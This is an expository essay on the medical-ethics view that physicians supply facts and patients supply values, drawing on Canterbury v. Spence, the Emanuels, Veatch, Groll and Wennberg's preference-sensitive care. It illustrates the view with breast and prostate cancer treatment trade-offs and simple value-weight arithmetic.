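# The Facts-Versus-Values Division of Labor Between Physicians and Patients

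## What the division of labor says and where it came from

The fact-value division of labor is a view in medical ethics about how physicians and patients should choose treatments together. The physician supplies the facts about what the illness is, how it will probably progress without treatment, and what each available treatment would probably do. The patient supplies the values, using them to judge those prospects and choose among them. The philosopher Dan Brock (1993), in *The ideal of shared decision making between physicians and patients*, called this a common ideal in his field and described the patient's contribution as "his or her own conception of the good". The view developed in opposition to an older one, in which the physician decided what was best and then sought the patient's agreement.

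In this setting, a fact is a claim about what is or will be the case, and it can be uncertain or a probability. A value judgment is a claim about what is good or bad, or worth a given sacrifice. A preference is one person's ranking of particular options, based on both her values and her beliefs about the facts. It can therefore change when she learns something new, even if her values stay the same. For example, a woman who prefers the larger of two operations because she thinks it will lengthen her life may change her mind when she learns that it won't. It is also a fact that she has a preference, and a nurse could record it in her chart. Defenders of the division deny only that medical training shows what she ought to prefer.

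### The choice in early breast cancer

Early breast cancer illustrates the view well because patients live about as long with either of the two main options. A surgeon can remove the whole breast (mastectomy) or remove the cancer and leave most of the breast (lumpectomy, or breast-conserving surgery), usually with radiation afterwards. *De-escalating breast and axillary surgery in breast cancer* (Sharaf, Seif and colleagues, 2026) brings together the long-term randomized trials. In the NSABP B-06 trial, 46 percent of the women who had breast-conserving surgery and radiation were alive after 20 years, compared with 47 percent of those who had a mastectomy. In a trial in Milan, the figures were 59 and 58 percent.

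Newer studies that follow women after they have chosen an operation tend to favor breast-conserving surgery over mastectomy. Wadsten, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *Survival after breast-conserving surgery and radiotherapy versus mastectomy*, give a good reason to be cautious about this pattern. Among 830 Swedish women, about 90 percent of those who had breast-conserving surgery were alive after ten years, compared with 76 percent of those who had a mastectomy. But the mastectomy patients were older and sicker and had larger tumors. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the risk of dying of breast cancer was nearly the same in both groups, though with a wide margin of error.

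The operations differ in other ways. The table draws on the National Cancer Institute's patient guide *Choosing Between a Lumpectomy and Mastectomy* and leaves out breast reconstruction.

| | Lumpectomy with radiation | Mastectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | Same | Same |
| Cancer returns in the same area within 12 years | 5 to 10 percent of women | About 5 percent |
| Radiation | Usually, often five days a week for up to six weeks | Sometimes |
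| Return to usual activities | Within two weeks for most women | Three to four weeks |
| Feeling | Remains | Numbness that may improve but never fully goes |
| Appearance | Much as before, with a small scar | Flat chest on that side, with a longer scar |

Reconstruction restores a breast-like shape, but it usually means more than one further operation, a recovery of six to eight weeks or longer, and little feeling in the new breast. Women who keep the breast may also do better afterwards on average. *Preoperative and Postoperative Change in Patient-Reported Health-Related Quality of Life Outcomes* surveyed 471 patients at one center before and after surgery, and satisfaction and well-being looked somewhat better after the smaller, breast-conserving operation. This is useful for a patient to know, but it describes how other women felt, and a woman who would lie awake worrying about a recurrence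 may have good reason to choose differently.

The National Cancer Institute follows the division of labor closely in its advice to patients choosing between breast surgeries. It tells them to learn the facts about their choices and then to think about what is important to them, such as how the breast will look or feel. The physician John Wennberg called such decisions preference-sensitive care.

### From a malpractice suit to a theory of decisions

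In American law, the view owes a great deal to *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI when he developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. In February 1959, the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on his spine. Canterbury and his mother testified that Spence had never mentioned a risk of paralysis, and that when she asked whether the operation was serious, he told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence put the risk of paralysis at about one percent and thought it bad practice to tell patients about it, because it might scare them away from surgery they needed.

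The D.C. Circuit's judges refused to let the medical profession set the standard for disclosure, although most American courts of the time would have asked what other physicians customarily disclosed. They wrote that it is "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician" to decide where the patient's interests lie, and that the patient cannot do this without knowing the alternatives and their hazards. A physician must therefore disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. The judges conceded that the ideal test would be what the actual patient found significant, but physicians would then have to guess at ideas they could hardly know. They excused silence in emergencies and where the disclosure itself would endanger the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment.

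Their rules of evidence closely resemble Brock's later formulation. A court normally needs medical experts to establish the risks of a treatment and the cause of an injury, but jurors can judge for themselves whether those risks would matter to someone deciding on surgery. Spence eventually won the case, according to Canterbury's obituary in the Valley News, but the doctrine remained in place. The ethicist Robert Veatch, who had his own argument against treating physicians as authorities on what patients should do, told the newspaper that the case was among the most important in medical ethics.

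Ten years after the ruling, the President's Commission worked out the ethics behind it in *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a study of informed consent that Congress had requested. Brock was on the Commission's staff. The report argued that medicine often has no objective criterion for a single best treatment, even when everybody agrees that the patient should get better. Surgery, medication and bed rest can all treat a slipped disc, for example, and a patient who became depressed during earlier months in bed may choose surgery despite its greater risks. A baseball pitcher with an inflamed elbow may prefer to keep taking cortisone even though a new position on the team would cure the problem. Neither choice is a medical mistake. Physicians whom the Commission surveyed made a similar distinction. They saw the choice of antibiotic for strep throat as mainly theirs, but two-thirds of them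 said that whether to continue aggressive treatment of a spreading cancer, after such treatment had already failed, depended mainly on personal values.

Two articles from 1990 put the division in its plainest form, and *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) quotes both at length. In one, Brock and the physician Steven Wartman described shared decision making, in which clinician and patient reach a treatment decision together. They said that physicians contribute their training and understanding of the alternatives, while patients contribute knowledge of their own aims and values, which lets them weigh the risks and benefits.

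The other article, *Anatomy of a decision* (1990) by the physician David Eddy, divided every treatment decision into two steps. The first is to estimate the outcomes of each option, which is a question of fact and rests on evidence. The second is to compare how desirable those outcomes are, which is a personal judgment. Eddy told his fellow physicians that they should ideally be "not in the picture" at the second step. Physicians can misestimate the odds at the first step or misjudge the patient's preferences at the second. For example, he wrote, they "might project their own preferences onto their patients". The blog post *The anatomy and pathology of clinical decision making* (2022) reproduces the passage.

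A little arithmetic shows how the steps fit together in the breast cancer case. Suppose that a woman's choice turns on just three things: losing the breast, going through radiation, and having the cancer come back in the same area. Let *b*, *t* and *r* stand for how bad each of these would be for her. On the National Cancer Institute's figures, keeping the breast adds at most about five percentage points to the chance of a local recurrence. If she would need radiation only after a lumpectomy, then the lumpectomy is better for her whenever

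*b* > *t* + 0.05*r*

The 0.05 comes from Eddy's first step, and a better study could change it. The letters come from the second step and are the patient's value weights, meaning how much each outcome matters to her relative to the others. If she dreads recurrence above everything, *r* is very large and mastectomy may well come out ahead. If the nearest radiation clinic is three hours away, *t* goes up. Two women can accept every number in the table and still choose different operations, and no further trial would show that one of them was wrong.

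### The informative model

The physicians Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel were early critics of the division of labor. They described four idealized relationships between physician and patient, one of which, the informative model, is the division of labor in its strictest form. The physician gives the patient all the relevant information, the patient selects a treatment, and the physician carries it out. The model assumes that there is a fairly clear line between facts and values, and that patients already know their own values and lack only facts. It leaves no role for the physician's values or the physician's opinion of the patient's values.

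To show the difference in practice, Emanuel and Emanuel imagined how physicians of each type would talk to the same patient, a recently divorced woman of 43 with a 3.5-centimeter breast tumor that had not reached the lymph nodes. The informative physician tells her that mastectomy and lumpectomy with radiation give the same survival, about 80 percent at ten years, and that without radiation the tumor returns in the breast in 30 to 40 percent of cases. The evidence on chemotherapy for women like her is mixed, and she could join a trial. Then the physician offers more information if she wants it, and stops. The paternalistic physician starts from the same finding on survival but tells her that lumpectomy with radiation is "to be preferred", and that a few months of hardship from chemotherapy are worth the possible extra years. Whether they are worth it is a value judgment, and this physician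 has made it on her behalf in the tone of someone reporting a test result. (In the remaining two models, the interpretive and the deliberative, the physician also helps the patient to work out her values or to reconsider them.)

The Emanuels then criticized the advocates of shared decision making. They argued that Brock and Wartman and Eddy promised a mutual dialogue but described the informative model "under a different label", with the patient making the value decisions and the physician reduced to a technician.

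The charge fits Eddy better than it fits Brock and Wartman. Their article was about competent patients whose choices defeat their own aims, such as someone who wants a long and productive life but refuses the treatment that would save it. According to Lagay's summary in *Physicians' Responsibilities in the Face of Patients' Irrational Decisions* (2003), they advise the physician to make sure that the patient understands the alternatives, look for causes such as unrealistic fear or a treatable depression, and try to change the patient's mind without coercion. If that fails and the patient is still competent, the physician must respect the choice. The informative physician could not try to change the patient's mind, since on the Emanuels' account that physician may not even make a recommendation. Later advocates also seem to expect physicians to do more than inform. The philosophical paper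 *Getting Obligations Right* (2020) describes a fair degree of consensus that in shared decision making physicians set out options with their benefits and harms, patients express their values, and physicians then recommend something.

### Knowledge, authority and speech

"Doctors supply the facts, patients supply the values" can be a description of what each party knows, a rule about who decides, or a rule about what physicians may say. People who accept it in one of these senses often reject it in another.

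The division of labor is a generalization about who knows what, and it has exceptions. Physicians usually know more than patients about what treatments do, and less about what the patients care about. But the Emanuels thought people are often unsure what they want, and one would hardly expect them to be surest when they are seriously ill.

The rule that competent patients decide does not depend on that generalization. The President's Commission gave two grounds for the rule. The first, that patients tend to be the best judges of their own well-being, is a claim about knowledge. The second, which the Commission considered more important, is respect for the person, and it would hold even if "an expert (or a computer)" could do the job better. Patients can also transfer their authority without any change in who knows what. On the Commission's view, a patient who asks a trusted physician to choose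 is still exercising self-determination, provided she understands that the decision was hers to give away. Patients' authority covers only the medically acceptable options, which always include no treatment, and does not entitle them to whatever treatment they demand.

The rule that physicians should keep to the facts is the hardest of the three to defend. Its defenders argue that a recommendation may pressure patients and so take away the control they are supposed to have. This is a real worry, since 88 percent of physicians in the Commission's survey believed that patients wanted the doctor to choose for them, and a physician who expects deference can easily get it. Yet 72 percent of the public said they wanted to decide jointly with their physicians, which is hard to do with someone who will not offer an opinion. Brock and Wartman wanted physicians to argue with patients who were defeating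 their own purposes. The Emanuels wanted them to go further and argue for the worth of particular health-related values. All four left the final choice with the patient. A surgeon who tells a woman, "You have said twice that you could not face a second operation, so I would lean toward mastectomy," breaks the rule but still leaves the decision to her.

Brock thought the division of labor was a reasonable rough guide, likely to produce sound decisions most of the time, but "too simplistic" as an ideal. Some of his doubts were about the physician's role. The view seems to assume that physicians can present the facts in a way that is neutral between values. Some critics question whether the sciences behind medicine are, or could be, value-free, and many hold that calling a condition a disease, or a body normal, is already a value judgment.

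## Why knowing medicine is not knowing what matters to a patient

Brock's doubts do not refute the central claim of the division of labor, that medical training does not teach physicians what a patient ought to prefer. Robert Veatch, whose degrees were in pharmacy and ethics, argued for it for almost forty years. In *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age* (1972), he imagined a physician counseling a pregnant woman who has taken thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around 1960. The physician tells her that the odds are against a normal baby and adds, "speaking-as-a-physician that is a risk you shouldn't take."

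The physician can know the odds from medicine. But whether the patient should take the risk also depends on how bad it would be for her to end the pregnancy and how bad it would be to have a child with a serious disability, which medical schools do not teach. Veatch asked what in medical training let the physician give this advice as a physician, rather than as a friend or a priest. He called the error the generalization of expertise, meaning that people treat an expert on the technical side of a subject as an expert on what someone ought to do about it. Veatch objected to the authority the physician claimed for the advice, even though the advice itself may be good.

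Veatch thought that a physician who supplied facts and then did whatever the patient asked would be no better than a plumber, and he doubted that anyone could present medical facts free of values. He preferred a kind of contract in which the patient's values set the framework for treatment and the physician makes the countless small decisions within it. A physician who cannot in good conscience accept the terms may withdraw. So Veatch already left a good deal to medical judgment in 1972, but he denied that physicians, or any other single group, have the authority to decide what counts as a good or a harm.

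### From thalidomide to "Doctor Does Not Know Best"

Veatch turned this complaint into a general argument in an article of 2000, "Doctor Does Not Know Best," and then in a book. Veatch (2009), in *Patient, heal thyself*, applied it to almost every routine procedure in medicine, and not only to contested ones such as abortion and euthanasia. The philosopher Daniel Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, quotes the article at length before replying to it. The argument comes down to four premises:

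1. Every choice of treatment involves a judgment about what would be best for the patient. That is a value judgment, even when the answer is so obvious that nobody notices making it.
2. A patient's medical well-being is only part of her well-being. People give up some health for the sake of work, money, religion or pleasure, and Veatch thought this rational. They may also have reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. One of his examples is a man who refuses a kidney from his identical twin because he fears complications for his brother.
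3. Physicians have no training in the other parts of well-being. Veatch listed the spiritual, legal, aesthetic, financial and mental parts (psychiatrists might object to the last). A physician who attends only to health therefore cannot say what is best overall, and one who claims to judge the whole of a patient's life has gone beyond medicine.
4. Medical goods conflict with one another, and medicine has no method for trading them off. Physicians can try to lengthen life, cure disease, relieve suffering or keep people healthy, and more of one may mean less of another. Veatch thought that physicians in the mid-twentieth century had increasingly equated the medical good with keeping the patient alive. Then came cases like that of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman who never regained consciousness and whose parents went to court in the 1970s for permission to turn off her ventilator. They made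 the public aware that medicine could have other goals.

If these premises are true, being an expert in medicine does not make anyone an expert in what a patient should choose. The most important premise is that medical goods can conflict. If they didn't, a physician could still say, "Medically, the drug is the better option, and the rest is up to you." But suppose the drug gives people with advanced cancer two more months of life on average, along with constant nausea. An oncologist can measure both effects but cannot learn from any trial how much nausea a patient should accept for the extra time, and until someone answers that question, "medically better" has no settled meaning.

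Veatch held in *Abandoning Informed Consent* (1995) that clinicians cannot guess which treatment would best serve a particular patient's interests, though they might guess better if they shared the patient's deepest values. By 2009 he went further and saw no basis for presuming that a clinician "can even guess at what is in the overall best interest of the patient," as the physician John Lantos quotes him in *Veatch Hates Hippocrates* (2010). Veatch wanted to abolish prescriptions. Physicians would certify the diagnosis and the patient's competence, and the patient would then choose the drug, the dose, the manufacturer, the length of treatment, and whether to take it as a pill or an injection.

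Lantos replied that such physicians could not even presume to know that smoking is bad for people. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland, in The New Republic's *Autonomy Amuck*, imagined a woman with peritonitis, a dangerous abdominal infection, who puts off surgery to watch her child wrestle in a championship match that evening. Nuland thought Veatch would have her doctor stand by. He added that a physician's main contribution is judgment, which takes long training and which nobody can hand to a patient along with the facts. This is surely true of judging how fast an infection will spread. But Nuland did not separate that from judging how much a championship match is worth to a mother, and it is much less clear that surgeons have any training in this.

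### Three reasons to keep a toe

Groll offered a way to separate them using the case of Horace Johnson, which comes from a casebook that Veatch co-wrote. Mr. Johnson is forty, uses a wheelchair and has had type 2 diabetes for ten years. He has wet gangrene in his fifth toe, and his physician, Dr. Garcia, believes he could die unless a surgeon removes it. Mr. Johnson refuses the operation. A psychiatrist finds him eccentric but sees no evidence of mental illness, so he is competent to decide.

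Groll imagined three reasons for the refusal. Mr. Johnson might believe amputation would not save him and that he will get better without it. He might believe God will cure him. Or he might accept everything Dr. Garcia tells him about gangrene and still rather die with ten toes than live with nine.

If he expects to recover by himself or through God's help, he and Dr. Garcia both want him to be rid of the gangrene, and they disagree about how to get there. Groll calls this a means-end disagreement. If he would rather die than lose the toe, they have an end disagreement, because they differ about what he should be aiming for. Groll then asks whether medical findings or medical reasoning could in principle settle the dispute. If they could, he calls it medically assessable. The two distinctions together give a table with four cells:

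| | Medically assessable | Not medically assessable |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end disagreement | "Amputation won't work," or "God generally cures this kind of gangrene" | "God will cure me" |
| End disagreement | (empty) | "I would rather die with ten toes than live with nine" |

A dispute can be medically assessable even if nobody has studied the question. If Mr. Johnson wanted to treat his gangrene with a diet of raw vegetables, Dr. Garcia couldn't cite a trial, because nobody uses that treatment. But someone could run one, and physicians know enough about bodies and vegetables to predict the result. Groll also counts the belief that God generally cures this kind of gangrene as assessable, since researchers can check whether people with advanced gangrene recover without surgery. The belief that God will cure Mr. Johnson in particular can't be checked this way. Dr. Garcia can point to people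 who believed the same thing and died, but Mr. Johnson already thinks his case is different from theirs, and waiting to see who is right wouldn't help him.

The cell for medically assessable disagreements about ends is empty because no study could show that a long life with nine toes is better than a short one with ten. Suppose researchers found that nearly everyone who loses a toe stops minding within a year. Mr. Johnson should hear about this finding, but it might change his mind only if he cares how he will feel in a year. If he values an intact body for its own sake, the finding is irrelevant. Groll claims only that evidence cannot *directly* show what matters. Once someone has specified what matters, evidence can show how to achieve it.

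People can also be mistaken about which kind of disagreement they are having. Groll describes a patient with body integrity identity disorder who feels that she should not have one of her legs and asks a surgeon to remove it. She and her physician both want her to be as healthy as she can be, physically and psychologically, but they mean different things by "healthy." Groll therefore classes their dispute as one about ends, though it seems to be only about means.

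### Do physicians ever know best?

One of Groll's objections to Veatch is that physicians do know best about many means. Once a patient has chosen an end, such as less pain or playing the trumpet again, her physician can often say which treatment will achieve it. Groll agrees with Veatch that the decision still involves a value judgment, but patient and physician share that judgment, so it isn't what they are arguing about.

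This is a good reply to Veatch's proposal that patients pick their own doses. It has little force against his 1972 position, which denied physicians authority over ends but expressly set aside the "procedures required to obtain a particular predetermined good." It also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because treatments have side effects. A surgeon and a woman with early breast cancer both want her to survive, but either operation serves that end, so if they disagree about which to choose, they probably disagree about other ends. Even the Mr. Johnson who would rather die than lose his toe would be glad to be rid of the gangrene if he could keep the toe.

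*Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) describes Fatima, a patient who loves loud live music and ignores her doctors' warnings that she may go deaf within a year unless she wears earplugs. Deafness would end the thing she loves, but suppose she would still take one more year at full volume over thirty years of muffled concerts. Her doctors' forecast would be correct, but they could not tell her, as doctors, that she is making a mistake. Physicians can claim to know best as physicians when one treatment does better on everything the patient cares about. That happens often, as with antibiotics for strep throat, but sharing a goal with the patient doesn't guarantee it.

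Groll's other objection is that Veatch confused having no special expertise with having no knowledge. An accountant has no professional expertise in whether people should drive home drunk, but she knows that they shouldn't. In the same way, Groll argues, Dr. Garcia can know that it is a bad decision to die to keep a toe or to count on a miracle. She knows this as any "ordinary, sensible person" would, not through her medical training. Physicians' lack of special expertise about ends therefore doesn't show that they don't know which ends are good for their patients, let alone that they can't guess.

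The objection succeeds against Veatch's later claims but not against his point about the generalization of expertise. Veatch originally asked why the physician had to give her advice *as a physician*, and Groll wants Dr. Garcia to avoid doing that. He suggests that she argue with Mr. Johnson but make clear when she is drawing on medical knowledge and when she is speaking only as someone responsible for his welfare. Otherwise, most patients will probably assume that whatever a doctor advises is medical advice. She could also ask a friend, a relative or a priest to talk to him. A physician who had no idea what was good for Mr. Johnson would have little reason to argue with him or to ask someone else to talk to him.

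The toe case doesn't settle how much physicians know in this ordinary way, because it is an easy one. Almost everyone would side with Dr. Garcia, and Veatch himself accepted that physicians sometimes know best. Decisions at the end of life are harder. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* cites many studies in which physicians differed in their values, and notes that they may disagree about such decisions even when they agree on the facts. If two physicians accept the same prognosis for a dying man but disagree about whether to continue treatment, they cannot both know what is best for him. Knowing him personally would help. *An "ethics of strangers"?* connects personal knowledge of patients with greater trust, which some studies link to better care. A woman's family doctor of twenty years may have a good idea of what she could live with after breast surgery, though her sister may have a better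 one.

### Why the patient decides

Veatch argues that physicians are no better than other people at judging what is good for a patient. That alone does not show that the patient should decide, since the choice could instead go to the patient's sister or a priest. Giving the patient authority requires a further premise, and the President's Commission had offered two possible ones: that patients know their own good, and that they should be respected as persons.

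Veatch believed that the decision belonged to patients whether they judged well or badly. In 1972 he listed individual freedom as a norm separate from doing good and avoiding harm, and used it to explain why society lets competent patients refuse blood transfusions even when most people think refusing will greatly harm the patient. He also warned against generalizing expertise in the same paragraph, so a reader could easily mistake the two points for one.

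Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, distinguishes two ways a patient's will can be decisive. His examples are two patients who need surgery to place a feeding tube. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he refuses because he does not think the surgery is worth the risk. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, does not adequately grasp the risks and benefits, and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been competent to make such decisions. Suppose doctors withhold the tube from each man because he doesn't want it. Bob's refusal settles the matter whether or not it is good for him, and Groll calls his will structurally decisive. Carl's refusal is one consideration in working out what would be good for him. Forcing surgery on him might be so traumatic that it did more harm than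 good, and having some control over his life may be good for him in itself. If these considerations outweigh the others, Carl's will is "substantially decisive," but only because of what it contributes to his good.

A doctor could therefore do what Bob wants and still fail to respect him. If she leaves out the tube because she has calculated that overruling him would upset him too much, she has treated him like Carl. Groll adds that authority over a decision works differently from authority about what is true. A patient's refusal gives a doctor a reason to stop even when she knows that stopping will do him no good, whereas an expert's word gives us no reason to believe a claim we know is false.

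Some explanations of why Bob has this authority lead back to well-being. John Stuart Mill called each person "the proper guardian of his own health" and argued that mankind gains more by letting people live as they see fit, in a passage that Cummiskey (2010) uses as an epigraph in *The Medical Relationship*. A patient's authority could rest on such general benefits and still bind her doctor in a case where it harms her. Groll leaves that possibility open, but he thinks Bob has a right. According to Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, Groll holds that paternalism toward competent adults always violates a right and is always wrong to that extent. This leaves room for cases where something else outweighs the wrong.

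The argument from expertise would not apply to a physician who always knew what was best for her patients. Bob could still refuse the tube, because respect for persons, which the Commission put first, would leave the decision to him. She could tell him with full confidence that he was making a mistake, and he would have an excellent reason to listen. If the patient's authority rested entirely on doctors' ignorance, the decision would pass to her.

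Some patients, such as Carl or someone who arrives unconscious, have no right to refuse that they can exercise. Physicians do not become experts on what matters in life because a patient cannot speak for himself, so they have no claim to the decision on that account. A surrogate has to judge what would be good for the patient, relying on the physician for the medical facts, but this isn't always possible. *Slow Codes are symptomatic of ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies* defends the medical profession's authority to judge, in some such cases, whether a small chance of success is worth pursuing, for example when the patient has left no instructions and keeps deteriorating despite treatment. Veatch's point about expertise does not rule this out, because somebody has to decide, and a society can give physicians the job without supposing that their training makes them good at it.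 If the physician did know best and the patient had no right to refuse, it would be hard to object to the physician simply deciding.

The right to refuse treatment also covers disputes in which the physician is the expert. Mr. Johnson has the right to refuse surgery because he thinks amputation doesn't work, even though Dr. Garcia knows far more than he does about whether it works.

*Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* warns that if physicians measure benefit by the patient's own values, doing good for her becomes much the same as respecting her autonomy. The two still differ, because people can choose badly by their own standards. *Value Promotion as a Goal of Medicine* treats serving patients' values as one proper aim of medicine, so it allows a physician to press a patient to consider that her refusal will frustrate those values. If Fatima most wants a lifetime of concerts, her refusal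 to wear earplugs may be such a case. Her doctors could then tell her that she was wrong about her own good, but she would still be entitled to refuse.

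## Preference-sensitive care: when no option is medically correct

The idea of preference-sensitive care came out of research by John Wennberg, a physician at Dartmouth Medical School who spent decades counting how often people in different parts of the United States had particular operations, tests and hospital stays. Neither illness nor patients' preferences seemed to explain much of the difference between places, and he called the unexplained part unwarranted variation. To find its causes, he sorted medical care into three categories.

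Wennberg (2002), in *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, distinguished three categories of care. Effective care has proven benefit and no substantial trade-offs, so virtually all eligible patients should get it. Preference-sensitive care is for conditions with two or more medically acceptable options, and the choice should depend on the patient's preferences. The frequency of supply-sensitive care follows the local supply of doctors and hospital beds. Each category has a different "right rate," meaning how often people in a population should receive the care.

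| | Example | Right rate | Usual problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective care | Eye exams for people with diabetes | Nearly everyone eligible | Too little of it |
| Preference-sensitive care | Surgery, radiation or monitoring for early prostate cancer | Whatever informed patients choose | The wrong patients get it |
| Supply-sensitive care | Follow-up visits for heart failure | Unknown | Too much of it |

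Effective care is the simplest case. Guidelines called for people with diabetes to have an eye exam at least every two years, and hardly anyone has a good reason to decline one. Yet Wennberg (2005), in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, reported that even in the best regions only about 75 percent of diabetic patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, got these exams, and in several regions fewer than half did.

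Medical evidence alone cannot determine the right rate of treatment for preference-sensitive care. The Dartmouth Atlas brief *Preference-sensitive care*, from Wennberg's research project, bases the right rate on the choices of patients who know their physicians' opinions but are not ruled by them. Two towns with the same amount of breast cancer might therefore properly have different rates of mastectomy. Surgeons in a town with the right rate can still treat their patients badly. If half the women in a town want a mastectomy, half want a lumpectomy, and the surgeon decides by tossing a coin, the rate will be about right, but about half the women will have the operation they didn't want.

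Supply-sensitive care often has no standard to compare its rate with. Wennberg found that a British handbook of medical evidence had nothing on when patients with heart failure should come back for another visit. Cardiologists tend to fill their appointment books, so patients in a region with twice as many cardiologists see them about twice as often. Wennberg believed that patients in the regions with the most care were getting too much. He cited a study by Elliott Fisher and colleagues in which patients with hip fractures, colon cancer or heart attacks died slightly more often in those regions. Such a comparison can't prove that the extra care did harm, but the study gives no sign that the care helped.

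Wennberg's categories overlap because he sorted care partly by why its use varied. He counted time in intensive care at the end of life as supply-sensitive, yet the choice between intensive care and going home depends heavily on what the patient values, and better evidence about intensive care would not settle it. The Dartmouth Atlas report *What Kind of Physician Will You Be?* notes that many patients would prefer to spend their last six months in a home-like setting, but that where they spend them often depends on their hospital's habits.

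### Broken hips and arthritic knees

Hip fracture repair is the Dartmouth Atlas brief's main example of an operation for which patients and surgeons nearly always want the same thing. Someone with a broken hip is in great pain, the diagnosis is almost always certain, and surgeons everywhere agree that they should operate. The brief lists no alternatives. Repair rates differ little between regions, and the differences seem to exist because people in some places break their hips more often.

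Arthritis is different. For an arthritic hip, medical treatment carries little risk but doesn't relieve the symptoms very well. A hip replacement relieves them very well but involves a long recovery and a modest risk of complications or death. Knee replacement involves much the same choice. With a slipped disc, the pain often goes away without surgery, and surgery often relieves it, but neither outcome is certain. Physicians also disagree about who needs these operations and how well they work. On the Atlas's measure of regional variation, knee replacement varied almost four times as much as hip fracture repair, and back surgery more than seven times as much.

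A health system also could not find the right rate of knee replacement by counting bad knees. The brief describes a Canadian study in which Hawker and colleagues interviewed people with knee pain and had physicians examine them. By the physicians' standards, more than ten times as many people were suitable for knee surgery as were having it, but only 14 percent of those suitable said they would prefer surgery.

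A steady rate across regions doesn't prove that a treatment is effective care. If every surgeon in the country treated breast cancer only with mastectomy, the rate would hardly vary, but many women would still have good reason to want another treatment. Even with a hip fracture, a man with a few weeks to live might prefer pain relief at home to an operation. Wennberg's categories describe typical patients, and "no alternatives" means none that most people would consider.

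### Weak evidence and trade-offs

A decision may have no medically correct option for two reasons. The evidence may be too weak to show which option works better, or it may be good and show that each option is better in some respects and worse in others. The Dartmouth Atlas brief counts both as preference-sensitive. It calls the evidence on survival in early breast cancer quite good, and the evidence on treating prostate cancer much weaker.

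More research on existing treatments can strengthen weak evidence, but it cannot remove a trade-off. If nobody knows whether an operation lengthens life, researchers can run a trial to find out. If the operation lengthens life by a year and leaves some people incontinent, a bigger trial will only measure the benefit and the harm more precisely. A new operation without the side effect would remove the trade-off by giving patients a better option.

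The distinction also affects what a physician should say. "It depends on what matters to you" is an honest answer to a patient who faces a trade-off, but a poor one if nobody has done the trial, because he can't judge from his values whether an operation works. He may have to choose anyway, and how he feels about taking risks will then play a part, but he should know that the operation's benefit is unproven.

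Early prostate cancer used to involve both problems. According to the brief, many of these cancers never affect a man's life, but some do, and removing the prostate carries substantial risks of incontinence and impotence. A British trial called ProtecT has since supplied much of the missing evidence. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a PSA test, a blood test that can detect prostate cancer before it causes symptoms. Of these men, 2,664 were diagnosed with localized cancer, and 1,643 of those agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. About a third were assigned to surgery, a third to radiotherapy with a few months of hormone treatment, and the rest to active monitoring, which meant regular PSA tests and a review of treatment if the results rose sharply or anyone became worried.

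Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) followed the men for a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, which Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues published the same day, describes the side effects the men reported in yearly questionnaires.

| Percentage of men | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
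| Cancer spread (metastases) | 9.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Started long-term hormone therapy | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Wore pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9 to 11 | 18 to 24 | 3 to 8 |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Leaked feces, year 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Got up at least twice a night to urinate, year 12 | 47 | 34 | 48 |

The researchers could not detect a difference in deaths from prostate cancer, and about 78 percent of the men were still alive, with similar numbers in each group. Surgery and radiotherapy both halved the risk that the cancer would spread, but each had its own side effects. By year 12, few men in any group could have intercourse, though the men on monitoring had kept the ability longest.

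ProtecT therefore resolved much of the uncertainty about early prostate cancer and left patients with a trade-off. A newly diagnosed man no longer has to guess whether he is likely to die of the cancer if he chooses monitoring. He can learn that about 97 percent of the men in each group had not died of the disease after 15 years, and then decide how much the other outcomes in the table matter to him. Hamdy and colleagues concluded that choosing a treatment means weighing its benefits against its harms. Donovan and colleagues kept quite strictly to the division of labor by deliberately setting no threshold for how large a side effect had to be before it mattered, so that patients and clinicians could judge this for themselves.

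Some uncertainty remains because only 45 men in the trial died of prostate cancer. The result is compatible with surgery cutting the risk of such a death by about two-thirds or raising it by about two-fifths. Even a two-thirds cut would mean only about two fewer deaths for every hundred men. The review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* warns that treatments with similar death rates may still differ on other outcomes. It also notes that the trial began before doctors used MRI scans to assess these cancers, so the trial's figures don't carry over directly to low-risk men under surveillance today.

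By the end, 61 percent of the men in the monitoring group had had surgery, radiotherapy or a similar treatment. The trial therefore in effect compared three ways to begin care, but that is the choice a newly diagnosed man has to make.

### A test for preference-sensitive choices

A choice is preference-sensitive if people who agree on all the probabilities could still rank different options first, because they give the outcomes different but reasonable value weights. The following example is invented. Suppose that treating a cancer raises a man's chance of survival by 3 percentage points, and that it causes lasting incontinence in 15 percent of the men who have it. Let *w* stand for how bad lasting incontinence would be for him compared with death. If he wouldn't mind it at all, *w* is 0, and if it would be as bad as dying, *w* is 1. If nothing else matters, the treatment is worth having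 when

0.03 > 0.15 × *w*, which means *w* < 0.2

Treating a thousand men would save 30 lives and make 150 men incontinent, or five for each life saved. The treatment is worth having only for a man who thinks incontinence is less than a fifth as bad as death. To estimate *w*, how bad he thinks incontinence is relative to death, he could imagine being permanently incontinent and ask himself the highest risk of immediate death he would accept for a certain cure. If his answer is 5 percent, his *w* is 0.05 and the treatment is worth having, but if it is 30 percent, the treatment is not.

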